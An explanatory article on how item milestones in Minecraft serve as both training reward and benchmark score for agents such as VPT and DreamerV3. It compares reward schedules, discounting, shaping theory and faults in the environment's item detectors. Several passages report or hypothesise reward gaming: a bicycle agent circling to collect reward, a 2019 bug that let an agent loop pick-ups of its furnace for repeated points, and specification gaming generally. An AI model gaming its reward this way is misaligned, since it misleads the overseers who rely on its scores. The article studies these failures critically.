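# Item milestones as both reward and benchmark in Minecraft agents

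## The path to a diamond, and why its steps became both reward and score

Minecraft is a video game about breaking, collecting and placing blocks. Since at least 2016, researchers have also used it to test artificial agents that learn to play. Since a first competition in 2019, much of their attention has gone to one task, obtaining a diamond. A player must first obtain eleven other items, from a log to an iron pickaxe, in a rough order known as the tech tree. An item milestone is the first time in a play-through that an agent obtains one of these items or the diamond. Researchers have rewarded agents for these milestones during training, then reported the same milestones as evidence of how well the agents play.

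### Survival mode

The Swedish studio Mojang released Minecraft in 2011, and it has since sold over 425 million copies, more than any other video game. Its world is made of one-metre blocks of soil, stone, wood, ore and other materials, which the player can break, carry and put down again. Each new game normally starts in a newly generated world with a different arrangement of forests, deserts, swamps and mountains, so knowing the way to a cave in one world does not help in the next.

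In survival mode the player begins with an empty inventory and has to gather or craft everything. Crafting turns items in the inventory into other items by fixed recipes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) count over 350 of these recipes in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper on an agent called DreamerV3. A few simple recipes work anywhere, but the recipes for tools need a crafting table, a block that the player places on the ground and opens.

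Tools come in tiers, which give the game its order. A pickaxe's material determines what it can mine. According to PC Gamer's *Everything you need to know about diamonds in Minecraft*, a pickaxe weaker than iron breaks diamond ore but yields nothing. Iron ore likewise requires a stone pickaxe or better, as Fandom's *Iron ore* explains, and a wooden one yields no ore.

Diamonds lie near the bottom of the world and are two to ten times rarer than the other ores, according to *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021). On the way down, players pass through dark places where monsters appear, and past lava, which kills players and destroys any item that falls into it. Players who die drop everything they are carrying. In ordinary play they come back to life and can retrieve their items, but in the DreamerV3 experiments and the competitions before them, death ends the attempt.

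### The twelve items

The table follows the order in which Hafner and colleagues list the items.

| Item | How a player gets it | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree; bare hands will do | Planks |
| Planks | Craft from logs | Sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe |
| Stick | Craft from planks | The handle of every pickaxe |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | The recipes for pickaxes and the furnace |
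| Wooden pickaxe | Craft from planks and sticks at the table | Mining stone |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with the wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe, furnace |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft from cobblestone and sticks at the table | Mining iron ore |
| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | Iron ingots, after smelting |
| Furnace | Craft from cobblestone at the table | Smelting |
| Iron ingot | Smelt ore in the furnace, with fuel | Iron pickaxe |
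| Iron pickaxe | Craft from ingots and sticks at the table | Mining diamond ore |
| Diamond | Mine diamond ore with the iron pickaxe | Diamond tools, beyond this list |

Each item appears once in the list, but a player needs several of most of them. Every pickaxe takes two sticks and three pieces of its material. A furnace takes eight cobblestones, according to Spiel Times' *How to make a furnace in Minecraft*, and one block of iron ore makes one ingot. Counting the wooden and stone pickaxes and the furnace, an iron pickaxe therefore takes at least six sticks, eleven cobblestones and three blocks of ore, plus fuel. An agent reaches the cobblestone milestone with the first of those eleven, but one cobblestone is not enough to build the next item.

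The steps also vary widely in length. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed people who knew the game well. The median player had a crafting table after about 50 seconds, wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. Guss and colleagues estimate that a human typically takes less than ten minutes to get an iron pickaxe, and an experienced player takes about twenty to get a diamond. These figures come from different groups of players, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, players seem to reach seven of the twelve milestones in roughly the first tenth of the time it takes to get a diamond, and the single step from iron pickaxe to diamond may take half of that time.

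The order isn't strict either. A player with enough cobblestone can make the furnace before or after the stone pickaxe. Agents can also skip steps. One that Baker and colleagues trained sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which requires neither logs nor planks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) found that another agent accidentally picked up small amounts of stone, iron ore and iron ingots from the explosions of monsters called creepers and from chests found in the game world. Some of those chests also hold diamonds. An iron ingot in the inventory is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that an agent has mined ore and used a furnace.

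### How an agent learns to play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with numerical rewards instead of instructions. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which in these systems is a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability to each possible action, such as stepping forward, turning the camera or striking. One play-through is an episode. It starts with an empty inventory in a new random world and ends at death, at a time limit or, in some set-ups, at success. After every action, the environment, meaning the game plus the researchers' code around it, returns a reward. On the diamond task, the reward is almost always zero and becomes positive when the agent reaches a milestone. The sum of the rewards in one episode is the return. Training means playing many episodes and adjusting the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become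 more likely.

Most algorithms do not maximise the plain sum, however. From each moment $t$ they maximise a version in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau}\, r_{t+\tau}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which DreamerV3 sets to 0.997. The agent acts twenty times a second, so a reward one minute away is 1,200 steps ahead and counts for $0.997^{1200}$, or about 2.7 per cent of its full value. A reward twenty minutes away counts for practically nothing. So when the agent starts chopping its first tree, the reward for the log matters a great deal, while the reward for the diamond hardly matters.

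Behavioural cloning uses no rewards. Researchers record people playing, together with every key press and mouse movement, and train a network to predict the person's next action from what the screen has shown so far. Training minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $a_t$ the action the person took and $o_1, \dots, o_t$ the observations up to that moment. The penalty is large when the network gave a low probability to what the person did. When the trained network plays, it does what a person would probably do next, including detours and delays, because training doesn't mark any recorded action as better than another. An agent that learns by cloning alone gets no reward for reaching milestones, so they serve only to measure its performance.

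### Six years of diamond hunting

- 2019 to 2021: A group led from Carnegie Mellon University ran the MineRL Diamond competitions, in which entrants trained agents on a fixed budget of computing and practice, with recordings of human play to learn from.
- 2022: OpenAI presented VPT, which combined cloning from web videos with reinforcement learning and was the first agent to craft diamond tools.
- 2023: Google DeepMind released DreamerV3 as a preprint in January. It practises inside a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and earn after an action, and it was the first agent to find diamonds without human recordings or a hand-made curriculum. *Nature* published the work in April 2025.
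- 2023: Voyager put a language model in charge of the player, through a scripting layer with ready-made high-level actions, and got about as far up the tech tree as DreamerV3.
- 2025: Dreamer 4, from Hafner and colleagues, was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded play.

### Double use

Double use means training an agent on the milestones and then measuring its success by the same milestones. The competitions built this into their rules. In the environment described in MineRL's documentation, the agent earns a reward the first time it obtains each of the twelve items in an episode. The competitions then evaluated agents in that environment, or in a version of it with scrambled observations and actions. Hafner and colleagues report the episode return as DreamerV3's score, which is very nearly a count of milestones because each one adds one point. Baker and colleagues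 rewarded VPT for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and reported how often it obtained those items.

Earlier items became both reward and score because diamonds are so rare. Guss and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random has practically no chance of finding one. An agent that never finds a diamond learns nothing from a reward for diamonds. No agent in the 2019 competition obtained a diamond, according to Microsoft's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge*, so a ranking by diamonds alone would have left them all tied at zero. Counting the earlier items let the organisers distinguish between them.

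It is legitimate to score an agent on the same reward it was trained on. Researchers in reinforcement learning routinely train an agent on the points of an Atari game and then report the points. The score shows whether the algorithm found behaviour that collects the reward, and whether it did so better than another algorithm with the same resources. The MineRL organisers wanted to know roughly this, so the reward was the right measure for their purpose. They were looking for algorithms that need less practice, and for the 2020 contest they allowed entrants 8 million samples of play and four days on a machine with one graphics processor.

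The score becomes doubtful evidence when people take it to show more than which milestones an agent reached. Guss and colleagues introduced the task as one that requires "long-term planning, hierarchical control, and efficient exploration methods", so readers may take a high score as a sign of planning. In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, Danijar Hafner, who led the work on DreamerV3, says a player has to "really understand what's in front of you", and calls the agent a significant step towards general AI systems. These are separate claims about planning, understanding and general skill, and the milestones bear on each differently.

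Planning is probably the hardest ability to infer from the score. People who knew the game wrote the list of rewarded items, which split a twenty-minute task into twelve shorter ones, each ending in a reward. An agent can get a long way by learning how to reach the next reward at each stage, without the diamond affecting its choices. An agent that did plan backwards from the diamond would collect the same rewards in much the same order, so a count of milestones does not distinguish the two.

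Hafner argues that the agent shows understanding because every episode takes place in a new random world, so "you can't just memorize a specific strategy". This is a strong argument about terrain, since an agent that reaches iron in a new world can't follow a stored route and must recognise trees, stone and ore in places it has never been. But the crafting rules are the same in every world, where planks always come from logs and a wooden pickaxe can always mine stone, so an agent could learn the order of crafting by rote. The milestones test whether it can find things in an unfamiliar landscape much better than they test whether it understands why it needs them.

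General skill in Minecraft means being able to do many different things, but the reward covers only twelve of the 371 items in the hierarchy that Guss and colleagues drew up. They estimate that working through the whole hierarchy would take one player several hundred hours. An agent's milestone score would be the same whether or not it could build a shelter, keep animals or trade with villagers. Hafner also told Scientific American that Dreamer improves "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do". Nobody showed DreamerV3 how to play, but the researchers did use the rewards to tell it which twelve items were worth having on the way to a diamond.

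## The three reward schedules, and why agents needed them

The list of milestones determines which items count, but researchers still have to decide how much each one is worth. The organisers of the MineRL competitions roughly doubled the reward from one item to the next. OpenAI's VPT team raised the reward in four tiers and spread each item's reward over the number of pieces a player needs. The DreamerV3 team gave every milestone one point. Because the milestones serve as both reward and benchmark, this choice affects both what an agent learns to pursue and which of two agents looks better.

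### What each item pays

The MineRL values below come from *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022). MineRL's current documentation lists the same twelve values, plus 2,048 points for a diamond shovel. VPT's schedule is the only one that rewards further copies of some items.

| Item | MineRL | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1/8 each, up to 8 | 1 |
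| Planks | 2 | 1/20 each, up to 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 4 | 1/16 each, up to 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 1/11 each, up to 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | none | 2/5 each, up to 5 | none |
| Torch | none | 1/8 each, up to 16 | none |
| Iron ore | 64 | 4/3 each, up to 3 | 1 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 4/3 each, up to 3 | 1 |
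| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 8/3 each, no limit | 1 |
| Diamond pickaxe | none | 8 each, no limit | none |
| Heart lost or restored | none | none | −0.01 or +0.01 |
| **Most before the first diamond** | 547 | 24 | 11 |
| **Most with one diamond** | 1,571 | 26.7 | 12 |

The totals are not comparable across columns, because multiplying every reward in a schedule by the same positive number does not change the best behaviour. Only the proportions matter. One diamond accounts for 65 per cent of the total reward available up to and including the diamond under MineRL's schedule, 10 per cent under VPT's and 8 per cent under DreamerV3's.

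### The designers' reasons

Guss and colleagues originally planned for MineRL to give a high reward for the diamond and smaller "auxiliary" rewards for its prerequisites. Kanervisto and colleagues explain that the values grow so fast because they wanted an agent that gets close to a diamond to outrank one that reliably obtains the early items. This was meant to prevent specification gaming, which is scoring high on the stated measure while missing the goal behind it. In the competition, an entrant could have done that by perfecting the wooden items and never going underground.

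The reward values make this unattractive. Most rewards in the MineRL list are nearly as large as all the earlier ones combined (the iron pickaxe is worth 256, and everything before it totals 291), and the diamond gives almost twice as much as everything before it. An agent that completed the list in 35 per cent of episodes and got nothing in the rest would earn about the same average reward as one that made an iron pickaxe every time but never found a diamond.

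This reason has more to do with ranking entrants than with training agents. The competition's research track banned reward shaping, or adding one's own rewards to guide learning, so entrants had to work with the official values. The introductory track had no such ban, and its winning team, WinOrGoHome, trained its agent on what Kanervisto and colleagues call "a more elaborate reward system". The organisers then scored the agent on the official one. So a schedule that ranks agents well need not be the best one for training them. The same team's research entry had to predict future rewards, and it predicted their logarithm, presumably because a network has trouble predicting values that range from 1 to over 1,000.

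Baker and colleagues designed VPT's reward schedule to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They worked backwards from that goal: the pickaxe requires three diamonds and two sticks, mining the diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on down to logs. They also added coal, which is used for fuel and torches, and torches, which improve visibility and keep enemies from appearing. The base reward was 1 for wood and stone items, 2 for coal and torches, 4 for iron items and 8 for diamond items. They divided each item's base reward by the quantity they expected a player to gather. Otherwise twenty planks would have earned twenty times the reward of one crafting table, and the agent might have kept making planks instead of building the table. They set no limit on rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, so that the agent would keep mining after the first diamond.

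Some entries on VPT's list aren't strictly necessary. Five logs are enough for everything on it, but the schedule rewards eight, because a player can turn spare logs into fuel, sticks or another crafting table if those run out. Baker and colleagues say they based the list on what people would expect to be useful, not on how a trained agent behaves.

Hafner and colleagues kept MineRL's twelve items for DreamerV3 but replaced the values with +1 each "to make the return easy to interpret". They also added 0.01 for each heart regained and subtracted 0.01 for each heart lost, and say that they did not investigate whether this helps. Episodes start at full health, so the health rewards can never add up to more than zero. The environment's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Standardized Minecraft Diamond Environment for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gives a return of 11.1 or more as a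 sign that the agent has reached all twelve milestones. That description applies the 0.01 to each health point, which is half a heart, rather than to each whole heart as in the paper. In both versions, a full health bar is worth at most 0.2.

The published experiments don't isolate how much these choices matter for learning. In preliminary runs, Baker and colleagues gave every item the same total reward, much as DreamerV3's schedule does, and one of the agents showed signs of smelting iron. The main runs with the four tiers got further, but the researchers had also changed the learning rate and the strength of the penalty that keeps the agent close to human play, so it's unclear whether the tiers caused the improvement.

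### The same play, scored three ways

The schedules can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose agent A obtains the eight wood and stone items in every episode and nothing more. Agent B obtains every item, including one diamond, in 10 per cent of episodes. In the other 90 per cent, it obtains only logs.

VPT's schedule requires some assumptions about quantities. Suppose A always gathers the full number of pieces that earn reward (eight logs, twenty planks, sixteen sticks and eleven cobblestones), but no coal or torches. B does the same for every item in its good episodes, including coal and torches, but makes no diamond pickaxe, and it gathers eight logs in its bad episodes. Neither has lost any health by the end. The average undiscounted returns are then as follows.

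| | MineRL | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 99 | 8 | 8 |
| Agent B | 158 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| How often B must succeed to draw level | 6% | 27% | 64% |

B clearly beats A under MineRL's schedule and clearly loses under the others. B averages $0.1 \times 1571 + 0.9 \times 1 = 158$ points under MineRL's schedule and $0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.1$ under DreamerV3's. The ranking doesn't depend on the assumed quantities. If A gathered only what its tools require, it would score about 6.2 under VPT's schedule instead of 8, and still beat B.

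Which agent is better depends on what it is for. Only B ever gets a diamond, so MineRL's ranking is right for a contest to get diamonds. Someone who wanted an agent that reliably makes stone tools would choose A, and would find DreamerV3's points a better guide. The bottom row of the table shows how often B must succeed completely to match A's score, given that it fails at almost everything in its other episodes. One episode in sixteen is enough under MineRL's schedule, but B would need nearly two in three under DreamerV3's.

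So a higher return means that an agent did better at whatever the schedule rewards most heavily, whether that is reaching later milestones or reaching milestones more reliably. It doesn't by itself mean that the agent is more capable, even when both agents played in the same world under the same rules.

### Why a reward for the diamond alone would not do

Rewarding an agent only for obtaining a diamond has two obstacles, which the item rewards address to different degrees. That schedule is otherwise the obvious one when the aim is a diamond, and it would remove any doubt about what a score means.

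An agent can only learn from a reward that it sometimes receives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an untrained agent has a 1 per cent chance per episode of getting each next item once it has the one before. It would get all twelve by luck in one episode out of $10^{24}$. If every item is rewarded, however, the agent gets its first log after about a hundred episodes, learns to repeat what worked, and gets planks after another hundred or so. The waiting times now add up instead of multiplying, and the total is in the thousands of episodes, or perhaps tens of thousands if each step takes many episodes to learn. Baker and colleagues trained VPT's agent for about 1.4 million episodes, which would be plenty with a reward for every item but far too few with a reward only for the last.

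The argument assumes that an agent can get each next item by chance, which depends on the controls. VPT's agent plays with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Baker and colleagues note that even an agent already facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to get one log, and that an agent attacking with probability one half at each step will manage this about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. When they trained a randomly initialized network on the full schedule, it earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. Item rewards were not enough with these controls, and the agent first had to copy human players.

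DreamerV3's agent can learn from scratch partly because its controls are easier. Making planks, for example, is one of its 25 actions, so an agent with a log in its inventory will soon do it by accident.

The other obstacle is discounting. Even an agent that has found diamonds before gives little weight to one that is far away. According to Baker and colleagues, human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after they have made an iron pickaxe. A reward of 1 at that distance is worth

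$$0.997^{10000} \approx 9 \times 10^{-14} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.999^{10000} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

at the discount factors of DreamerV3 and VPT respectively. The difference between 0.997 and 0.999 looks trivial, yet it changes the result by a factor of about 500 million.

The value of the distant diamond is small in VPT and practically zero in DreamerV3, and nothing in DreamerV3's algorithm compensates for this. Hafner and colleagues scale down large returns before using them to train the agent, but leave small ones unchanged to avoid amplifying noise. They also give the agent a slight reward for keeping its choices varied, with a weight of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. In a rough comparison, that weight is over three billion times the value of the distant diamond.

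Increasing the reward for the diamond helps surprisingly little, because discounting shrinks it so quickly. At a discount factor of 0.997, a reward loses half its value for every 231 steps of delay, or about 12 seconds of play. MineRL's reward for the diamond is four times its reward for the iron pickaxe, which offsets two halvings, or about 23 seconds of delay. For a diamond 10,000 steps away to be worth one point to the agent, its reward would have to be about ten trillion points. The competition's own score is an undiscounted sum, so each item counts at its full value there. Raising the discount factor towards 1 is an alternative, but the agent then has to estimate the sum of many more uncertain events, which makes learning noisier.

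Rewarding the earlier items reduces the effect of discounting by shortening the distance to the next reward. An agent holding a log is only a few actions from the reward for planks, and in DreamerV3 a reward 100 steps away keeps 74 per cent of its value. This works for eleven of the twelve milestones but not for the last, because no schedule rewards anything between the iron pickaxe and the first diamond, apart from leftover pieces on VPT's list.

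DreamerV3 nevertheless found diamonds. Perhaps the agent covers the distance faster than people do, and the search for iron has already taken it underground. There, it only needs to come near a diamond occasionally by chance. After a few finds, seeing diamond ore is itself worth nearly a full point, and then so is reaching a place that often leads to seeing ore. The reward's influence spreads backwards in this way, though it stays weak beyond a minute or two.

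### Do item rewards change the best strategy?

If the item rewards are only meant to help an agent reach diamonds, they should ideally not change the best strategy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when added rewards leave the best strategy unchanged.

They were responding to a kind of failure that had already occurred in practice. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, cites an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

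The remedy is to give each state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in it. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the added reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Moving to a better state earns something, and moving back costs as much, so circling no longer pays. The theorem is that with additions of this form, every policy that is best for the new rewards is also best for the original ones, and vice versa. The potential can be anything. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any addition of another form may make a worse policy look best, unless one knows something more about the task.

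The reason becomes clear on adding up the extra rewards over an episode that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't influence the starting state. If the potential at the end is zero, nothing the agent does can change the total of the additions, so they can't favour one strategy over another. In episodes that end, the final potential must be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a nonzero final potential would bias the total and could change which policy is best.

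We can test the Minecraft schedules by treating the diamond as the original reward and the eleven earlier items as additions. The natural potential is the points the agent has earned from milestones so far. This depends on what happened earlier in the episode, not just on what the agent is holding now, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the history of states.

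With one point per milestone and DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the formula would give an agent with eight milestones $0.997 \times 9 - 8 = 0.973$ for reaching a ninth, close to the one point it actually gets. But while the agent had eight, it would lose $8 - 0.997 \times 8 = 0.024$ on every step without a new milestone, and it would lose all its points when the episode ended. None of the three schedules makes either deduction, so their item bonuses fail the condition.

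DreamerV3's reward for hearts comes much closer to potential-based shaping, with health as the potential. Losing a heart and recovering it cancel out, and death brings health to zero. The reward lacks only the small deduction at each step and a final deduction for remaining health if the agent survives to the time limit.

The once-per-episode rule prevents the kind of failure seen in the bicycle example. Without it, an agent might repeatedly put down a crafting table and pick it up to collect more reward until the episode ended. But the rule doesn't prevent an agent from settling for partial success. For example, a careful strategy might obtain all eleven earlier items in every episode but a diamond in only 5 per cent of them, while a bold strategy might obtain a diamond in half of all episodes and only the eight wood and stone items in the rest. The bold strategy obtains diamonds ten times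 as often, and it earns more on average under MineRL's schedule (835 to 598). But it earns less under VPT's (17.3 to 24.1, with at most one diamond per episode) and DreamerV3's (10 to 11.05), so an agent that perfectly maximised either of those two returns would choose the careful strategy.

MineRL's schedule would also score the careful strategy higher if the bold one succeeded less often. At a 20 per cent success rate, the bold strategy would still yield four times as many diamonds as the careful one but earn only 393 points.

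How much this matters is debatable. The theorem leaves room for exceptions when more is known about the task, and in Minecraft we know that the earlier items are prerequisites of the diamond. An agent that got a diamond in every episode would collect nearly all the other rewards along the way, and under MineRL's and DreamerV3's schedules hardly any other agent could earn more. The conflict arises only while success is uncertain, but that has been true for every agent trained on these schedules so far.

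It would be easy to fix the schedules by subtracting an agent's milestone points by the end of the episode, but then an agent that died with an iron pickaxe would earn no more in total than one that never found a tree. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the environment rewards only the goal and the final potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. Its method therefore leaves a potential in the final state, giving up the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy in exchange for faster learning. The Minecraft schedules can be defended in the same way, because a guarantee about the best way to get a diamond is of little use to an agent that never sees one.

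But that defence applies only to training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which an agent trains on the shaped rewards but is evaluated on the original ones, so the evaluation will show if the added rewards have led it astray. When item milestones serve as both reward and benchmark, the evaluation includes the added rewards, and an agent that had learned the careful strategy would score higher despite collecting fewer diamonds. This problem would not be visible in the return, but it would show up in the success rates for each item, which both the VPT and DreamerV3 papers report.

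The MineRL rules define success as the average sum of rewards, so the items can be read as part of the goal rather than an aid to it. On that reading, rewarding them distorts nothing, but the result is a weighted score for collecting twelve items, which is weaker evidence of an agent's ability to obtain diamonds than the task's name suggests.

### When the next reward points the wrong way

Item rewards can also mislead an agent while it is learning, even if they favour the right strategy in the end. Baker and colleagues say their own schedule is "deceptive" in some places.

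An agent has just made a wooden pickaxe at its crafting table. It next needs to collect cobblestone and then make a stone pickaxe, which also requires a table. A good player spends a few seconds breaking the table and takes it along to use once there is enough stone. But the quickest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down immediately, which leaves the table on the surface.

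In an invented but plausible example, an agent that digs at once, leaving its crafting table behind, gets cobblestone after 100 actions but a stone pickaxe only after 900, because it has to climb back up or build another table. If it takes the table along, it gets cobblestone after 160 actions and the pickaxe after 300. Each item is worth one point in total, as under VPT's schedule. At VPT's discount factor, digging at once is worth $0.90 + 0.41 = 1.31$ points and taking the table along is worth $0.85 + 0.74 = 1.59$, so the schedule favours the better habit of taking the table.

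But the agent hasn't learned this yet. Until it has made a few stone pickaxes, it can learn only from the cobblestone reward, which favors digging at once, 0.90 to 0.85. So it learns to leave the table behind. As it gets better at this, it is less often next to a table with cobblestone in its inventory, the only situation in which it could discover the stone pickaxe. The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because it concerns which policy is best, not whether an agent will find it.

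None of the three schedules removes this trap, since all of them reward cobblestone before the stone pickaxe. MineRL's gives twice as much reward for the pickaxe, but that makes no difference to an agent that has never made one. An agent with spare wood can easily undo the mistake by building a second table underground. This is one of the uses Baker and colleagues had in mind when they rewarded three more logs than the recipes require, although their trained agent rarely collected them. In DreamerV3's environment, an agent that has planks left needs only two actions, one to craft the table and one to place it. No reward there encourages the agent to carry spare planks, so it has to learn to do so from the single point it gets for the stone pickaxe.

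## What the environment counted as obtaining an item

A reward schedule sets each item's reward, but a program still has to determine when the agent has obtained the item. It usually does this by checking the inventory. If the agent had no furnace before an action and has one afterwards, the program counts the furnace as obtained. A program can also detect game events, such as a block of diamond ore breaking.

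An inventory count doesn't record how the agent got an item, so an iron ingot taken from a chest looks the same as one smelted in a furnace. If the environment counts events instead, an agent that breaks diamond ore and dies before reaching the diamond still gets credit, even though it never had the diamond.

When the milestones are both reward and score, one detector feeds both. If $w_i$ is the reward for item $i$ and $d_i$ is the number of times the detector fires for it in an episode, the return is

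$$G = \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ should be 1 if the agent obtained the item and 0 if it didn't. Any error in $d_i$ changes the training reward and the reported score by the same amount, so comparing the two can't expose it. Training can also make the error bigger. If the detector counts items the agent didn't obtain, the agent learns to trigger those false detections, and its score rises. If the detector misses real successes, the agent gets less reward for them and is less likely to repeat them, and the low score looks like a lack of ability. Detecting either fault requires another source of information, such as a person playing the game by hand.

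### The furnace loop

MineRL's *General Information* describes a diamond environment that rewards each item once per episode and a sister environment, "Dense", that gives the reward every time the agent obtains the item. During the 2019 competition, version 0.2.4 of the software broke the once-only rule. A competitor reported in the forum thread *Repeated reward for logs and furnace* that the agent earned a reward every time its number of logs or furnaces went from zero to one, and an organiser confirmed the fault.

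In ordinary play, an agent could earn the point for a log more than once, by turning its last log into planks and then chopping another tree. It could also put down a furnace, break it and pick it up again for 32 points each time. Doing this 32 times earned as many points as a diamond, without any searching underground.

An agent could earn 448 points by picking up its furnace fourteen extra times, which equals the combined reward for iron ore, an iron ingot and an iron pickaxe. It could therefore match the score of an agent that had made the pickaxe, without mining any iron.

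An agent that discovered this loop would probably have stayed in it. Suppose, as a guess, that one round takes ten seconds, or 200 steps, and that the discount factor is 0.997. Just after a pick-up, continuing the loop is worth about 39 points:

$$32\,(x + x^2 + x^3 + \dots) = \frac{32\,x}{1-x} \approx 39, \qquad x = 0.997^{200} \approx 0.55$$

Suppose that an agent that left the loop would get all the remaining items at the same time, from iron ore to the diamond, for 1,472 points, and could then go back to its furnace. Leaving would earn more points than staying only if the agent got those items in less than about a minute.

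The fix came in version 0.2.5. MineRL's *[IMPORTANT] Announcement* says the loop had led to "arbitrarily high rewards on the leaderboard". Under the once-only rule no episode can earn more than 1,571 points, so a higher average proves a fault, but an agent that used the loop less would have been harder to spot. The announcement also told competitors to retrain their agents, which had learned from the faulty rewards. If the milestones had only been a score, the organisers could have corrected the detector and retested the old agents.

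The same release fixed two faults that made scores too low. Version 0.2.4 gave no reward for cobblestone, so an agent that stopped after making a wooden pickaxe and one that went on to mine stone with it both scored 19 points. Submitted agents also couldn't equip the wooden pickaxe, which they needed to mine stone. An agent stuck on 19 points may therefore have learned the next step.

Another competitor pointed out in *How is the "reward" on leaderboard page computed?* that scores such as 152, 158 and 160 were impossible for a single episode. The log is the only item with an odd reward, so the total for an agent that has collected a log must be odd. An organiser replied that the leaderboard was showing the sum over all episodes instead of the average. The evaluation was also doubling every reward, so a log earned 2 points instead of 1. Doubling everyone's score would not change the ranking,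 but a later post noted entries of 1.72, 30 and 158 side by side, apparently on different scales. The organisers promised to rerun the submissions.

One apparent fault reported in that thread was harmless. The competitor, controlling the agent by hand, broke a log and received the reward one frame before the log appeared in the inventory. An organiser explained that the reward for an action arrives before the next observation, so the agent had earned its points.

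### Diamonds that earned nothing

The diamond itself had the opposite fault. When a player breaks diamond ore, the diamond sometimes goes straight into the inventory and sometimes has to be collected from the ground. The original MineRL environment ended the episode when the ore broke but gave the reward only for a diamond in the inventory. Hafner and colleagues discovered this when people played the game to test DreamerV3's environment. They write that many successful episodes ended without the reward because the player had not yet collected the diamond. They removed this ending condition, so their episodes continue until the player dies or 30 minutes have passed.

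They don't say how many diamonds went unrewarded. If it was half, an agent that mined a diamond in 2 per cent of episodes would have had a reported success rate of 1 per cent, and its average MineRL score would have been about 10 points too low. The effect on training could be more serious, because an agent that finds a diamond only a handful of times has few chances to learn that diamonds earn a reward, and this fault would remove half of those chances.

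Neither the reward nor the score could have revealed the problem, because an agent that broke the ore and one that never came near a diamond could both finish with 547 points. A person playing the game can see the diamond lying on the ground. Diamond counts from the original environment are therefore best read as minimums. Hafner and colleagues built on MineRL 0.4.4, a later version than the one with the furnace loop, so it is unclear whether the problem also affected the 2019 competition, in which no agent obtained a diamond.

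DreamerV3's environment also gives the agent a record of the largest number of each item it has held at any time in the episode. This maximum doesn't fall when the agent puts down its furnace, so a detector that fires only when the maximum first rises above zero would prevent the furnace loop. The agent needs this record anyway, because its current inventory doesn't show whether it has already earned the reward for a log.

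### Items without the skill

A detector that works as intended can still give credit for an item that the agent obtained by an unusual route. For example, the VPT agent trained from scratch got sticks by breaking leaves, a method Baker and colleagues call easy but inefficient. An agent could in principle earn VPT's full point for sticks this way without ever cutting down a tree.

The Dreamer 4 paper reports results for an agent that had only copied human play, a version of VPT fine-tuned on videos of the early game. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, the agent obtained cobblestone in 69 (6.9 per cent) but never obtained a wooden pickaxe, so it must have got the cobblestone without one, such as from a creeper explosion. It also obtained iron ore in one episode and an iron ingot in one, though it never had a stone pickaxe or a furnace. It never obtained a diamond.

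The published success rates limit how often this could have happened with other agents. If more episodes contain an item than contain the tool it normally requires, the difference is the minimum share that used a side route. For the VPT agent, that minimum is 6.9 per cent for cobblestone, which covers every episode in which it obtained the item. The finished Dreamer 4 agent had a wooden pickaxe in 96.6 per cent of episodes and cobblestone in 95.9 per cent, so its minimum is zero. Its maximum is 3.4 per cent, the share of episodes without a wooden pickaxe, so a competent agent that has cobblestone has almost always had the pickaxe too.

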